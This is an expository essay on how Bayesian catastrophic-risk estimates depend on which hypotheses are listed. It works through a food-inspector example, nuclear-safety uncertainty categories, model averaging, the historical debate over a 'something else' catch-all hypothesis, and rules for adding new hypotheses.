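# How catastrophic-risk estimates depend on the hypotheses considered

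## What does it mean that a probability depends on the hypotheses considered?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do very large-scale harm, such as a reactor accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material or a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. Such events are rare, and some have never happened, so an analyst cannot estimate their probability by counting past cases the way an insurer does with car crashes. Instead, the analyst describes ways the catastrophe could happen, judges how probable each one is, and combines these judgements into a total. Each described route from a hazard to serious harm is usually called a threat model.

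The total risk estimate covers only the routes to catastrophe that somebody listed, so a missing route adds nothing to it, however likely that route is. Less obviously, a missing hypothesis also affects how one should read the evidence for the listed hypotheses, and adding it can turn near-certainty into roughly even odds. One can see where this happens in Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and has a fixed rule for revising them in light of evidence.

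### Bayes' theorem and its denominator

The analyst starts with a hypothesis set, which is a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, $H_1, \dots, H_N$, over which she distributes probability. Every other hypothesis is unlisted, whether she left it out knowingly or never thought of it. Threat models may not be mutually exclusive, because two routes to disaster can be open at once, but she can fix this by listing each combination as a separate hypothesis.

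For each listed hypothesis she needs two numbers. The prior, $P(H_i)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood, $P(E \mid H_i)$, is the probability of the evidence $E$ if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

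The numerator is the prior times the likelihood for one hypothesis. The denominator adds up this product for all $N$ hypotheses, which makes the posteriors sum to 1. Each posterior therefore depends on the list of hypotheses through this sum. By dividing by it, the analyst assumes that exactly one listed hypothesis is true and splits the full 100% among them. An unlisted hypothesis gets a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

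Now take the ratio of two posteriors:

$$\frac{P(H_i \mid E)}{P(H_j \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_j)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E \mid H_j)}$$

The normalising sum cancels in the odds between two hypotheses, so those odds don't change when the analyst adds a third, provided she keeps the ratio between their priors the same. (Whether she should always do so is a separate question about the rules for adding hypotheses.) The absolute probabilities can still change, and any of them can fall nearly to zero.

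### The food inspector

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food safety inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legally required precautions against food poisoning. She visits anonymously, orders five dishes and tests each with a strip that detects a harmful strain of Salmonella. She assumes that the strips work perfectly, and that 1% of dishes are infected if the restaurant takes the precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive.

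The likelihood of five positives is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ for a safe kitchen and $0.2^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. With a prior of one half each, the normalising sum is about $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, and the posterior for the safe kitchen is about 3 in 10 million. The remaining probability goes to the careless kitchen, at odds of 3.2 million to 1.

That would ordinarily settle the matter, but five positives out of five were very improbable even for a careless kitchen, with a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The posterior doesn't reflect this because the division removed it. Another five positive dishes would make the problem worse by pushing the odds to about 10 trillion to 1. The inspector reconsiders because the likelihoods are so low, and she realizes that the strips themselves may be contaminated, so that they turn positive whatever is on the plate. If so, the likelihood of five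 positives is 1.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give all three hypotheses the same prior, and contaminated strips then come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. That is rather generous to the strips, since presumably nowhere near a third of all batches are bad. Suppose that contamination is much rarer, and that the two kitchen hypotheses split the remaining prior evenly:

| Prior for contaminated strips | Posterior for contaminated strips | Posterior for careless kitchen, good strips | Posterior for safe kitchen, good strips |
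|---|---|---|---|
| not listed | 0 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38% | 62% | 0.00002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 14% | 0.000004% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 2% | 0.0000005% |

In every row, the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the safe one before rounding. The rows use the same evidence and differ only in the list of hypotheses and the prior for the new entry.

How much an addition matters follows from a short expression. Write $S$ for the old normalising sum, and let the new hypothesis have prior $q$ and likelihood $L$. Every old posterior then shrinks by the factor

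$$\frac{(1-q)\,S}{(1-q)\,S + q\,L}$$

Here $S$ is $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ and $L$ is 1, so contamination becomes more probable than both kitchen hypotheses together once its prior passes about 1 in 6,250. A far-fetched explanation that fits the evidence well can overtake the listed ones because they fit it so badly. The same expression shows when omitting a hypothesis is harmless. At a prior of 1 in a million, contaminated strips would reach a posterior of only 0.6%. A new hypothesis that fitted the evidence no better than the old ones did on average ($L = S$) would have a posterior equal to its prior.

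The constant odds can mislead, though, because they compare two hypotheses that both assume good strips. The inspector wants to know whether the kitchen is careless, and results from contaminated strips are no evidence about that. If contamination is equally likely in either kind of restaurant, then under the contamination hypothesis the chance of a careless kitchen is still the even chance she started with. The total probability of a careless kitchen, counting both good and contaminated strips, therefore drops from near-certainty to 81%, 57% or 51% as the prior for contamination rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

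So the arithmetic in the first calculation was correct, and the result was the probability of a careless kitchen on the supposition that the strips worked. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this reading for Bayesian results in general: they guide belief only for someone who supposes, for the time being, that the true theory is among those under consideration. Sprenger (2017), in *Conditional Degree of Belief*, likewise argues that all probabilities in Bayesian inference are relative to a model. Wenmackers and Romeijn raise an objection to their own view. An inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, and she can't work out from a probability that holds only under a supposition what to believe without it. They concede the point and accept this limitation in order to leave room for new theories. They add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list, but decline to give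 it a definite prior.

### Parameters, models and gaps

"The estimate is uncertain" can mean that an input is poorly known, that experts disagree about how to model something, or that the analysis has left something out. Nuclear engineers have a separate term for each, because their risk assessments are large enough for all three to matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the terms in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers use this method to trace how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause a reactor accident.

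Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model, such as a component's failure rate. Most of these failures are rare, so data on them are scarce. The analyst expresses her uncertainty about each input as a probability distribution and carries it through the calculation. The food inspector could do the same with her 20% infection rate. If she thought infection rates of 10%, 20% and 30% equally likely in a careless kitchen, she would average the three likelihoods and get about $9.2 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly three times the earlier figure, but she would still be considering the same explanations.

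Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to represent some aspect of the plant and none is clearly more correct than the others. The NRC's examples include how the seals on a reactor coolant pump behave after a loss of cooling, and whether a system needs one working pump or two in a given accident. The inspector's doubt about whether a kitchen is safe or careless is also model uncertainty, if we treat each hypothesis as a small model of how dishes become infected.

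Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the assessment leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's assessment may not cover earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and assessments typically exclude the effects of ageing and of how the operating company is organised. Other omissions are unknown to everyone involved. For a known omission, the analyst can calculate a pessimistic upper limit on the risk and show that it is too small to matter. The NRC states that these bounding calculations cover only known omissions, and it relies on other protections, such as safety margins, against unknown ones. Contaminated strips were an unknown omission, or unconceived alternative, until the inspector thought of them.

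The reactor and restaurant examples are not exactly parallel. A reactor assessment that omits earthquakes can be right about every accident it includes and still underestimate the total risk. If the restaurant inspector's strips are contaminated, both of the original hypotheses are false, which statisticians call misspecification.

There is also no sharp border between parameters and models, as the NRC concedes. The inspector's three hypotheses differ only in the rate of positive tests: 1%, 20% and 100%. She could have begun with a single model in which that rate is an unknown parameter, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After five positives, she would then expect the next strip to turn positive with probability 6/7, or 86%, which is a far better forecast than 20% if the strips are contaminated. But she would also conclude that the kitchen was extraordinarily filthy, because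 the model still leaves out contaminated strips as an explanation. A wider parameter range can therefore improve the forecast without including the correct explanation, which is one reason to be wary of claims that a flexible model has solved the problem of missing hypotheses.

### What averaging over models covers

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, objected to the standard practice of the time, in which an analyst selected one model and then proceeded as if it had generated the data. That ignores the doubt about the selection and leads to overconfident conclusions. Their remedy was to keep several models and average their results, weighting each model by its posterior probability, and in their examples this also gave better predictions of new data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write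 the average for any quantity of interest $\Delta$, given data $y$ and models $M_1, \dots, M_K$, as

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\,p(M_k \mid y)$$

The weights $p(M_k \mid y)$ come from Bayes' theorem, with each model in the role of a hypothesis. The likelihood of a whole model is itself an average over the possible values of its parameters $\theta_k$:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

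The integral accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, and the sum accounts for uncertainty about which of the listed models is correct. Neither formula has a term for the case in which all $K$ models are wrong.

Even among the hypotheses considered, a seemingly harmless choice about one parameter can decide which model gets most of the weight. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly affects the estimate of the parameter, because the prior is already practically flat over the relevant range, but it cuts the posterior probability of the whole model by a factor of roughly 10 or 100.

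Suppose the inspector wants the probability that a sixth strip will turn positive. Averaging over her two original hypotheses gives 20%, and no choice of priors could have given more, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. If she adds the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, with a prior of 1 in 100, the probability rises to about 99%.

Statisticians distinguish three situations in which one might average across models. In Yao and colleagues' description, a problem is "M-closed" if the true model is on the list but unknown. It is "M-complete" if the true model is outside the list and the analyst keeps the list for convenience, for instance because the fuller model is too hard to compute. It is "M-open" if the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down. Yao and colleagues consider ordinary Bayesian averaging appropriate for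 the closed case and flawed for the open one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated research systems, recommends that such systems separately check whether any of their models fits the data adequately, because a model's high posterior probability only shows how it compares with the other candidates.

A longer list of hypotheses helps if it happens to include the right one, and computers can now lengthen lists easily. In a method called Large Language Bayes, a language model writes candidate statistical models, and the method averages them. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) still treats the problem as M-open, arguing that there is no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates.

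According to the NRC, reactor analysts typically choose one modelling approach and then test how much the result changes under others, though a few large studies have taken a weighted average of alternative models. If every model considered puts the yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 100,000, the estimate will also be below 1 in 100,000, whether analysts choose one model or average several. This is true even if the plant's most likely route to an accident is missing from all the models.

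## Can a "something else" hypothesis complete the list?

An analyst who worries that her list of hypotheses is incomplete can add an entry for everything she has left out. The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed this at a seminar in London, and *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) contains a transcript of the discussion. Dennis Lindley, a fellow Bayesian, took his side. Their main opponent was George Barnard, who preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods alone.

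### The exchange between Barnard, Savage and Lindley

Dividing by the normalising sum is legitimate only if the list contains every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Barnard thought nobody could ever draw up such a list. Someone with more imagination or information can always later propose an explanation that no one had considered. An analyst who allows for this no longer knows the normalising sum, and Barnard concluded that probability then has no advantage over likelihood.

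Savage agreed that nobody can name every hypothesis, but said one can always complete the list by adding "something else", the catch-all hypothesis. The longer list is logically exhaustive because either some listed hypothesis is true or none is, so its probabilities sum to 1. Savage conceded that the probability of the data under "something else" would be "particularly vague". He thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually "definitely very small".

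Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Someone who asks for it has in effect listed every possible temperature and nothing else. But californium might turn straight from solid to vapour, or soften gradually as glass does, and then it has no melting point. He said that Bayes' theorem would still convert a thermometer reading into a probability distribution over temperatures, conditional on there being a melting point. The calculation uses neither the prior probability that there is no melting point nor the likelihood of the reading if there is none.

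This defence differs from the one Savage started with. An analyst who puts the catch-all on the list hopes to get an unconditional probability for each hypothesis, but the californium calculation gives only probabilities conditional on the catch-all being false. The example is also easy for Savage because he could name the alternatives. A chemist could work out roughly what a thermometer would show if californium behaved like glass, for instance.

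Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Bayes' theorem needs hypotheses that imply a probability for the data, and this one doesn't. Lindley thought the objection was irrelevant. He took a posterior to mean only a probability among the hypotheses suggested so far, and said statisticians would add a brilliant new one if somebody proposed it. M. S. Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and above zero the next, which is inconsistent. Lindley replied that its prior had never been zero, because he had reserved a probability of ε for other hypotheses and was describing how he distributed the remaining 1 − ε. Mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny, but Barnard pointed out that it could be anything up to 1 and remarked that "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley accepted any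 value of ε except 1.

Lindley's reserve of ε answers Bartlett's point but not Barnard's next complaint, which was about comparing results. One experiment might give a probability of one third that a penny is unbiased, and another, with a different list of alternatives, might give one third for a different penny. Barnard saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley said that all probabilities are conditional, that a third still means a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this would hold only if you knew the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, with stakes returned if the condition proved false, but Barnard said this was not what they were aiming at.

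I think Lindley is right about the bets and Barnard about most other decisions. Suppose that after the experiments "something else" has a probability of 1% for one penny and 50% for the other. The fair odds for a conditional bet are the same for both pennies. But "unbiased" was on both lists, so it is false whenever "something else" is true, and the outright probability of being unbiased is 33% for the first penny and 17% for the second. A regulator comparing two reactors needs outright probabilities, because she can't call off the comparison if one plant turns out to have a fault that nobody listed.

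Egon Pearson told the Bayesians that they know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but forget it when they reach the answer. Savage ended by agreeing with Lindley that the numbers assigned to the catch-all are irrelevant to someone interested in probabilities conditional on "not something else". That is true, but anyone who settles for those conditional probabilities has given up on completing the list.

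### The two missing numbers

An analyst who does want a complete list needs a prior $c$ for the catch-all and a likelihood $\ell$ of the evidence under it, as for every other hypothesis. Adding the catch-all multiplies every listed posterior by $\frac{(1-c)\,S}{(1-c)\,S + c\,\ell}$, where $S$ is again the normalising sum over the listed hypotheses alone. Adding contaminated strips had the same effect for the food inspector. She could set $\ell = 1$ for the strips, but she would have had no value to use for "something else".

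Barnard's penny shows how much depends on $\ell$. An experimenter considers two hypotheses equally probable: the penny is fair, or it lands heads 75% of the time. She tosses it 20 times and gets 20 heads. The likelihoods are about 1 in a million for the fair penny and 0.0032 for the biased one, so the posterior for the bias is 99.97%. Now she sets aside a prior of 1% for "something else":

| Likelihood of 20 heads under "something else" | Posterior for "something else" | Posterior for the 75% penny |
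|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (about the same as for a fair penny) | 0.0006% | 99.97% |
| 0.0016 (the average for the listed hypotheses) | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 61% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |

The tosses don't help her choose a row, but they make the choice matter more, because $S$ shrinks with every head. After 40 heads, giving the catch-all a likelihood of 1 would leave the biased penny with a posterior of 0.05%. For any $c$ above zero, once $S$ is small compared with $c$, a high enough $\ell$ can push the posterior of any listed hypothesis close to zero.

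Because $\ell$ is an average over everything in the catch-all, it can be low even though the catch-all includes a hypothesis on which the evidence was bound to occur. If 20 tosses give a jumbled sequence, the hypothesis that this exact sequence was fated gives it a likelihood of 1, but there is a similar hypothesis for each of the million or so other sequences. If all these hypotheses are equally plausible, the average likelihood of the observed sequence is about 1 in a million, the same as for a fair penny. The average is higher for twenty heads, because a penny with two heads is much more plausible than a penny fated to produce one particular jumble. To find $\ell$, then, the experimenter would have to assign probabilities to hypotheses that she hasn't written down.

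The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, considered it hopeless to estimate the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all. The catch-all includes discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the estimate would require guessing the future history of science. He called it a hypothesis only "in a Pickwickian sense", meaning not in the usual sense of the word.

### Doing without the numbers

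Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in a 1970 essay on scientific inference, wanted to keep it on the list as a mark of open-mindedness. Salmon reports that Shimony wanted fairly low priors for the theories scientists have explicitly proposed and a fairly high one for the catch-all, because experience has taught that science is difficult and frustrating. Wenmackers and Romeijn, however, report that he suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. The two accounts are compatible if "fairly high" is a rough judgement not used in Bayes' theorem. On Salmon's account, at least, Shimony disagreed with Savage, who thought the catch-all was usually very improbable.

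An analyst has good reason to refuse to give the number. A figure for $c$ would be of little use without one for $\ell$, and it would make the result look better founded than it is. But if she refuses, she has no normalising sum, so she can give the odds between listed hypotheses but not an outright posterior for any of them.

Salmon was content with the odds, from which $c$ and $\ell$ cancel along with the normalising sum. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, therefore proposed that scientists compare only the theories they actually have. Someone who prefers theory $T_1$ should switch to $T_2$ on evidence $E$ exactly when

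$$\frac{P(E \mid T_2)}{P(E \mid T_1)} > \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}$$

that is, when the evidence favours $T_2$ by more than the priors favoured $T_1$. Galileo's observation that Venus goes through a full set of phases has a likelihood of 1 on Copernicus's theory and 0 on Ptolemy's, which decides between those two whatever the priors.

Likelihoods can cause problems for listed theories too. If the earth circles the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers of Galileo's time saw no shift. A Copernican could add the assumption that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. This raises the likelihood of seeing no shift to 1, and the question becomes how plausible such distances are. The same method doesn't work for "something else", because it has no content to add an assumption to.

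The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had a third theory, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. It accounted for the phases of Venus and for the missing shift, and Salmon considers it clearly the best available theory until Newton. It was false, but nobody could have discovered that by comparing the three theories.

In Salmon's other example, no theory did well. In 1831 the optician David Brewster reviewed the evidence on whether light consists of waves or particles. The wave theory explained far more, but neither theory could explain why some gases block light of one precise wavelength and let through light of almost the same wavelength. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point, since such absorption lines later helped to overthrow classical physics. Someone who only compared the two theories would have kept preferring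 the wave theory, even though neither explained the absorption lines. Salmon acknowledges that his formulas don't evaluate any theory on its own.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar complaint in her commentary on the London exchange, *The "catch-all" factor*. A ratio can favour one hypothesis over another even when there is no good evidence for either, and it isn't clear that a ratio of 50 means the same thing in two different problems. Having only ratios is a more serious problem in risk assessment, because an engineer who knows that a burst pipe is ten times as probable as a failed pump doesn't yet know whether the reactor is safe.

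Barnard's other way to avoid assigning numbers to the catch-all was to test a hypothesis without stating any alternative. He cited the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who asked whether the orbits of the planets would lie so nearly in one plane by chance. On this approach, alternatives are worth constructing only if the data don't fit the simple hypothesis.

David Cox had just shown why such a test is less neutral than it looks. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability density of the data under the hypothesis, and let the tester count large values of some quantity $t(x)$ against it. Mathematically, Cox said, her choice of $t$ is equivalent to postulating a family of alternatives

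$$f_\theta(x) \propto f_0(x)\,e^{\theta\,t(x)}$$

with the original hypothesis at $\theta = 0$. Pearson put the same thing in terms of the planets: if Bernoulli had suspected that the orbits repel one another, he would probably have used a different test. So one can discover that a list is inadequate without knowing $\ell$, though a given test is good at detecting only some kinds of inadequacy.

### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

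Savage gave no argument for his claim that "something else" is usually very improbable. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in a book of 2006, drew on the history of science to argue for something close to the opposite, at least for fundamental theories. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, sets out the argument in detail. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Scientists often arrive at fundamental theories by elimination: they consider the competing explanations, refute all but one, and accept the one that remains.
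2. Elimination is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible explanations before they begin.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported at least as well, and that later scientists accepted.
4. Present scientists are probably no different in this respect.
5. So there are probably plausible alternatives to today's fundamental theories that nobody has conceived, and scientists shouldn't believe those theories to be literally true.

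Stanford's evidence for step 3 comes mainly from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that parents' features directly cause their offspring's features, and he didn't consider that both might have a common cause in inherited material. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that a hereditary unit's effect depends on its relations to other units. August Weismann didn't conceive of a way for specialised cells to each keep a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Later biologists adopted the ideas that these three men missed, so Stanford can say that they were serious scientific possibilities, unlike the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving everybody.

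Critics have focused on the move from step 3 to step 5. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford's cases are oversights by individuals. Science as a whole corrected all of them fairly quickly, and today's scientific community is much larger. Stanford replies that the space of possible theories appears to have no clear bounds, so more people and more time need not exhaust it.

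Ruhmkorff grants that individuals are bad at noticing alternatives, but denies that this shows there are any left to notice. People may be bad at detecting tigers, he says, but it doesn't follow that there is probably always a tiger. He also thinks that the sample is biased. Stanford's main cases are all theories that scientists have since replaced, so each was bound to have an alternative. Current theories can't count for or against the argument because nobody knows yet whether they will last. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) report in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that Juha Saatsi doubts the argument is new. He sees two older arguments in it, one that the evidence often fits more than one theory and another that most past theories turned out to be false. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* adds that the argument depends on which alternatives count as relevant, and finds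 difficulties whether relevance is decided by objective probability or by the judgement of past or present scientists.

These objections weaken step 5 considerably, but they do much less to support Savage. A scientist can doubt that there is always an unconceived alternative and still notice that the catch-all has repeatedly contained the theory that later scientists accepted.

How much this matters for a favourite theory depends on the size of $c$. Ruhmkorff works this out in a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. When scientists eliminate a listed theory, its probability goes to the remaining theories and to the catch-all in proportion to what they already have. Unless some evidence counts against the catch-all, the highest probability that a listed theory $H_i$ can reach is

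$$\frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_i) + P(H_c)}$$

where $H_c$ is the catch-all. If Stanford is right that there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best listed one, then the catch-all should have at least about the same probability as that best theory, and the ceiling is about one half. For example, give the best theory 30%, the catch-all 30%, and two rivals 20% each. After scientists refute both rivals, the best theory and the catch-all have 50% each, and there is nothing left to eliminate. With a catch-all of 3%, the same theory would have risen to 91%.

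The ceiling holds only if nothing counts against the catch-all. A theory could in principle exceed it by predicting a result that would be improbable if every listed theory were false. But scientists would need a value for $\ell$ to show this, and Ruhmkorff agrees that it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against an unstated theory.

Ruhmkorff's main objection is that Stanford can't say where the argument applies. Stanford accepts that elimination is often justified, as when a mechanic finds a fault by ruling out the alternatives. His argument targets only fields where there is good reason to doubt that scientists can exhaust the plausible possibilities. Ruhmkorff considers two ways of identifying these fields and rejects both.

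A list of hypotheses can look complete when it isn't. In Stanford's cases, scientists thought they had considered every plausible explanation and were wrong. Even a logically exhaustive list may be too coarse to use. For example, humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or nowhere. But geneticists now compare many hypotheses about how much different archaic populations contributed, and those four options are little help in choosing among them.

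The other way is to go by a field's history. But it is unclear what the failures of Darwin's generation imply for modern genetics, which is a very different science, or whether they imply anything for chemistry. Ruhmkorff concludes that scientists may reasonably differ about how probable the catch-all is, and that Stanford hasn't shown that they must disbelieve their best theories.

I find the objection convincing against Stanford's general conclusion, but it can't be used to support a low number. If nobody can tell which fields have overlooked something important, we can't assume that any particular field is safe. The biologists' oversights also don't apply directly to reactors or pandemics, where the more relevant history is how often earlier risk assessments missed something important.

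### Jaynes and the telepathy experiment

Even where Savage is right about the prior, he may be wrong about the posterior. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Gloria Stewart took part in a telepathy experiment with 37,100 trials, each with a one-in-five chance of guessing right. By luck she should have scored about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly scored 9,410, nearly 26 standard deviations higher.

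The probability of getting exactly this score by chance is on the order of $10^{-139}$. It is small partly because there are so many possible scores that even the most probable one, 7,420, has a probability of only about 0.5%. But even a hypothesis that makes every score from 0 to 37,100 equally probable gives 9,410 a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which is more than $10^{133}$ times its probability under chance.

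Suppose that telepathy is a hypothesis of this sort, and that a sceptic gives it a prior of 1 in a billion. If her list contains only chance and telepathy, Bayes' theorem makes her practically certain of telepathy. Jaynes was not persuaded, and he didn't need to give telepathy a prior of zero. The experimenters might have cheated or made mistakes, and he considered many explanations of this kind more plausible than telepathy. Suppose the sceptic had given deception and error together a prior of 1 in 1,000, low enough to leave them off the list, and that they too could have produced any score. Their likelihood is then the same as telepathy's, so the data leave the odds between them at a million to one. The probability of deception or error is then 99.9999%, and that of telepathy is 1 in a million. A still more astonishing score would only have made chance less probable, and nearly all the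 probability chance lost would have gone to deception or error.

Before the experiment, the sceptic could have believed in good faith that "something else" was very improbable, which was Savage's condition for using it. After the experiment, it is nearly certain. Its prior was 1 in 1,000, but any prior above roughly $10^{-134}$ would have made it more probable than chance. Savage's claim can therefore be true when an analyst draws up her list but badly wrong once the data are in.

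Jaynes had an advantage over anyone using a bare catch-all, because he knew he was reviving deception, a familiar hypothesis whose likelihood one can at least guess. This hardly matters for Mrs Stewart's score, because almost any value of $\ell$ would overturn chance. The 20 heads are a harder case, since the conclusion there changes with $\ell$ over a range that reasonable people might disagree about.

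The example can also help people find out what their priors are. The chapter of Jaynes's book that contains it, *Queer uses for probability theory*, opens with Good's idea of running probability theory backwards to measure the strength of one's own beliefs. Someone who hears of Mrs Stewart's score and immediately suspects a trick learns that she already thought trickery more probable than telepathy. Savage had agreed in London that reasoning in this direction is equally legitimate. But the method requires a specific rival hypothesis, so it can't reveal a person's prior for something she has never thought of.

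Unlike Mrs Stewart's score, the evidence about catastrophes usually consists of mostly uneventful years. Suppose the listed routes give a reactor a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Thirty years without an accident then have a likelihood of 99.97% under the listed routes and at most 100% under "something else". So the uneventful years can't noticeably raise the probability of "something else", and they lower it only to the extent that an unlisted fault would have caused an accident by now. If unlisted faults would rarely cause an accident within thirty years, the posterior stays close to the prior. A prior of 1% might well count as "very small" in Savage's sense, but it would double the estimated risk if an unlisted fault carried even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year.

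## What should happen to the probabilities when a new hypothesis is added?

Once an analyst thinks of a specific hypothesis that was missing from her list, she can usually work out how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, which she couldn't do for "something else". The food inspector, for example, knew that contaminated strips would turn positive every time. But she still had to add the new hypothesis to her list and give it a share of the probability, and Bayes' theorem has no step for doing that.

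### Why conditioning can't add a hypothesis

Bayesians revise their probabilities by conditioning: after learning $E$, the analyst adopts the posteriors from Bayes' theorem as her new probabilities. A hypothesis she had never thought of has no prior to update, because it wasn't among the propositions to which she assigned probabilities. Giving it a prior of zero doesn't help, since conditioning would leave it at zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes two ways to picture the problem. In the first, an ideal Bayesian already has a probability for every theory that anyone will ever invent, so no theory is ever new to her. In the second, she has divided the full 100% among the hypotheses she knows and has nothing left for a new one.

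Conditioning narrows the set of possibilities to those that fit the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that adding a hypothesis widens the set, so it requires a separate rule.

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour identified a related puzzle, known as the problem of old evidence. Once the analyst has conditioned on $E$, $P(E) = 1$, so $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$ for every $H$. It therefore seems that facts she already knows can't support a theory she thinks of later. Yet scientists do treat known facts as support for new theories. Astronomers had known about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. The food inspector likewise had all five positive results before she suspected the strips.

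Daniel Garber proposed that when a new theory explains facts scientists already knew, they still learn something new, which is that the theory implies those facts. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but they note that one can condition on this discovery only if the theory is already in the domain of the probability function. The analyst therefore has to work out how to add a new theory before she can ask how the old evidence bears on it.

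### Taking the prior from the catch-all

Suppose a regulator wants to know how traces of a dangerous virus are getting out of a high-security laboratory. She lists three threat models, assumed to be mutually exclusive: worn air filters, faulty waste treatment, and staff who skip decontamination. Their priors are 50%, 30% and 20%. The observed pattern of traces has a probability of 0.02 if the filters are to blame and 0.04 under each of the other two models, so the posteriors are 33%, 40% and 27%. Then she learns that couriers bring samples in packages that sometimes leak. Leaking packages would produce this pattern with probability 0.3.

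The philosopher John Earman described one way to make room for a new hypothesis, which he called "shaving off" from the catch-all. Suppose the regulator had set aside a prior of 28% for "something else", leaving 36%, 21.6% and 14.4% for her three hypotheses. She could now give 8 of those 28 percentage points to the courier hypothesis and keep 20 for whatever else she has missed. The other three priors would not change.

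Earman objected that each new theory's prior comes out of what earlier theories left in reserve, so later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If each new theory takes half of the remaining reserve, the tenth gets less than a thousandth of the original amount. He also doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution, in which the new theory may change the whole space of possibilities rather than just fill a gap in it.

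Wenmackers and Romeijn also shave a new hypothesis's prior off the catch-all's. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior $c$ and likelihood $\ell$ stay in every formula as symbols without values, so the denominator of each posterior is still $(1-c)\,S + c\,\ell$, where $S$ is the normalising sum for the listed hypotheses alone.

When a new hypothesis with likelihood $L$ takes an amount $p$ from the catch-all, a smaller catch-all remains, with prior $c'$ and likelihood $\ell'$:

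$$c = p + c' \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,\ell = p\,L + c'\,\ell'$$

The denominator doesn't change, because the analyst has only replaced part of an unknown term with something she can calculate. She still can't give any posterior a numerical value, but she can now compare the new hypothesis with the older ones. Earman's worry about dwindling priors doesn't arise as long as $c$ has no value, though the two philosophers concede that it returns as soon as someone assigns $c$ a value.

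Their "silent" version drops the symbols. The analyst states every probability on the supposition that the truth is on her current list. When the list grows, she chooses a posterior $r$ for the newcomer directly and scales down the rest:

$$P(H_i \mid E, \text{longer list}) = (1-r)\,P(H_i \mid E, \text{old list})$$

For the laboratory, the two versions give different results even if the regulator uses the figure of 10% in both:

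| | Filters | Waste | Staff | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with three hypotheses | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% | not listed |
| Couriers added with a *prior* of 10% among the four | 15.8% | 18.9% | 12.6% | 52.6% |
| Couriers added with a *posterior* of 10% among the four | 30.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% | 10.0% |

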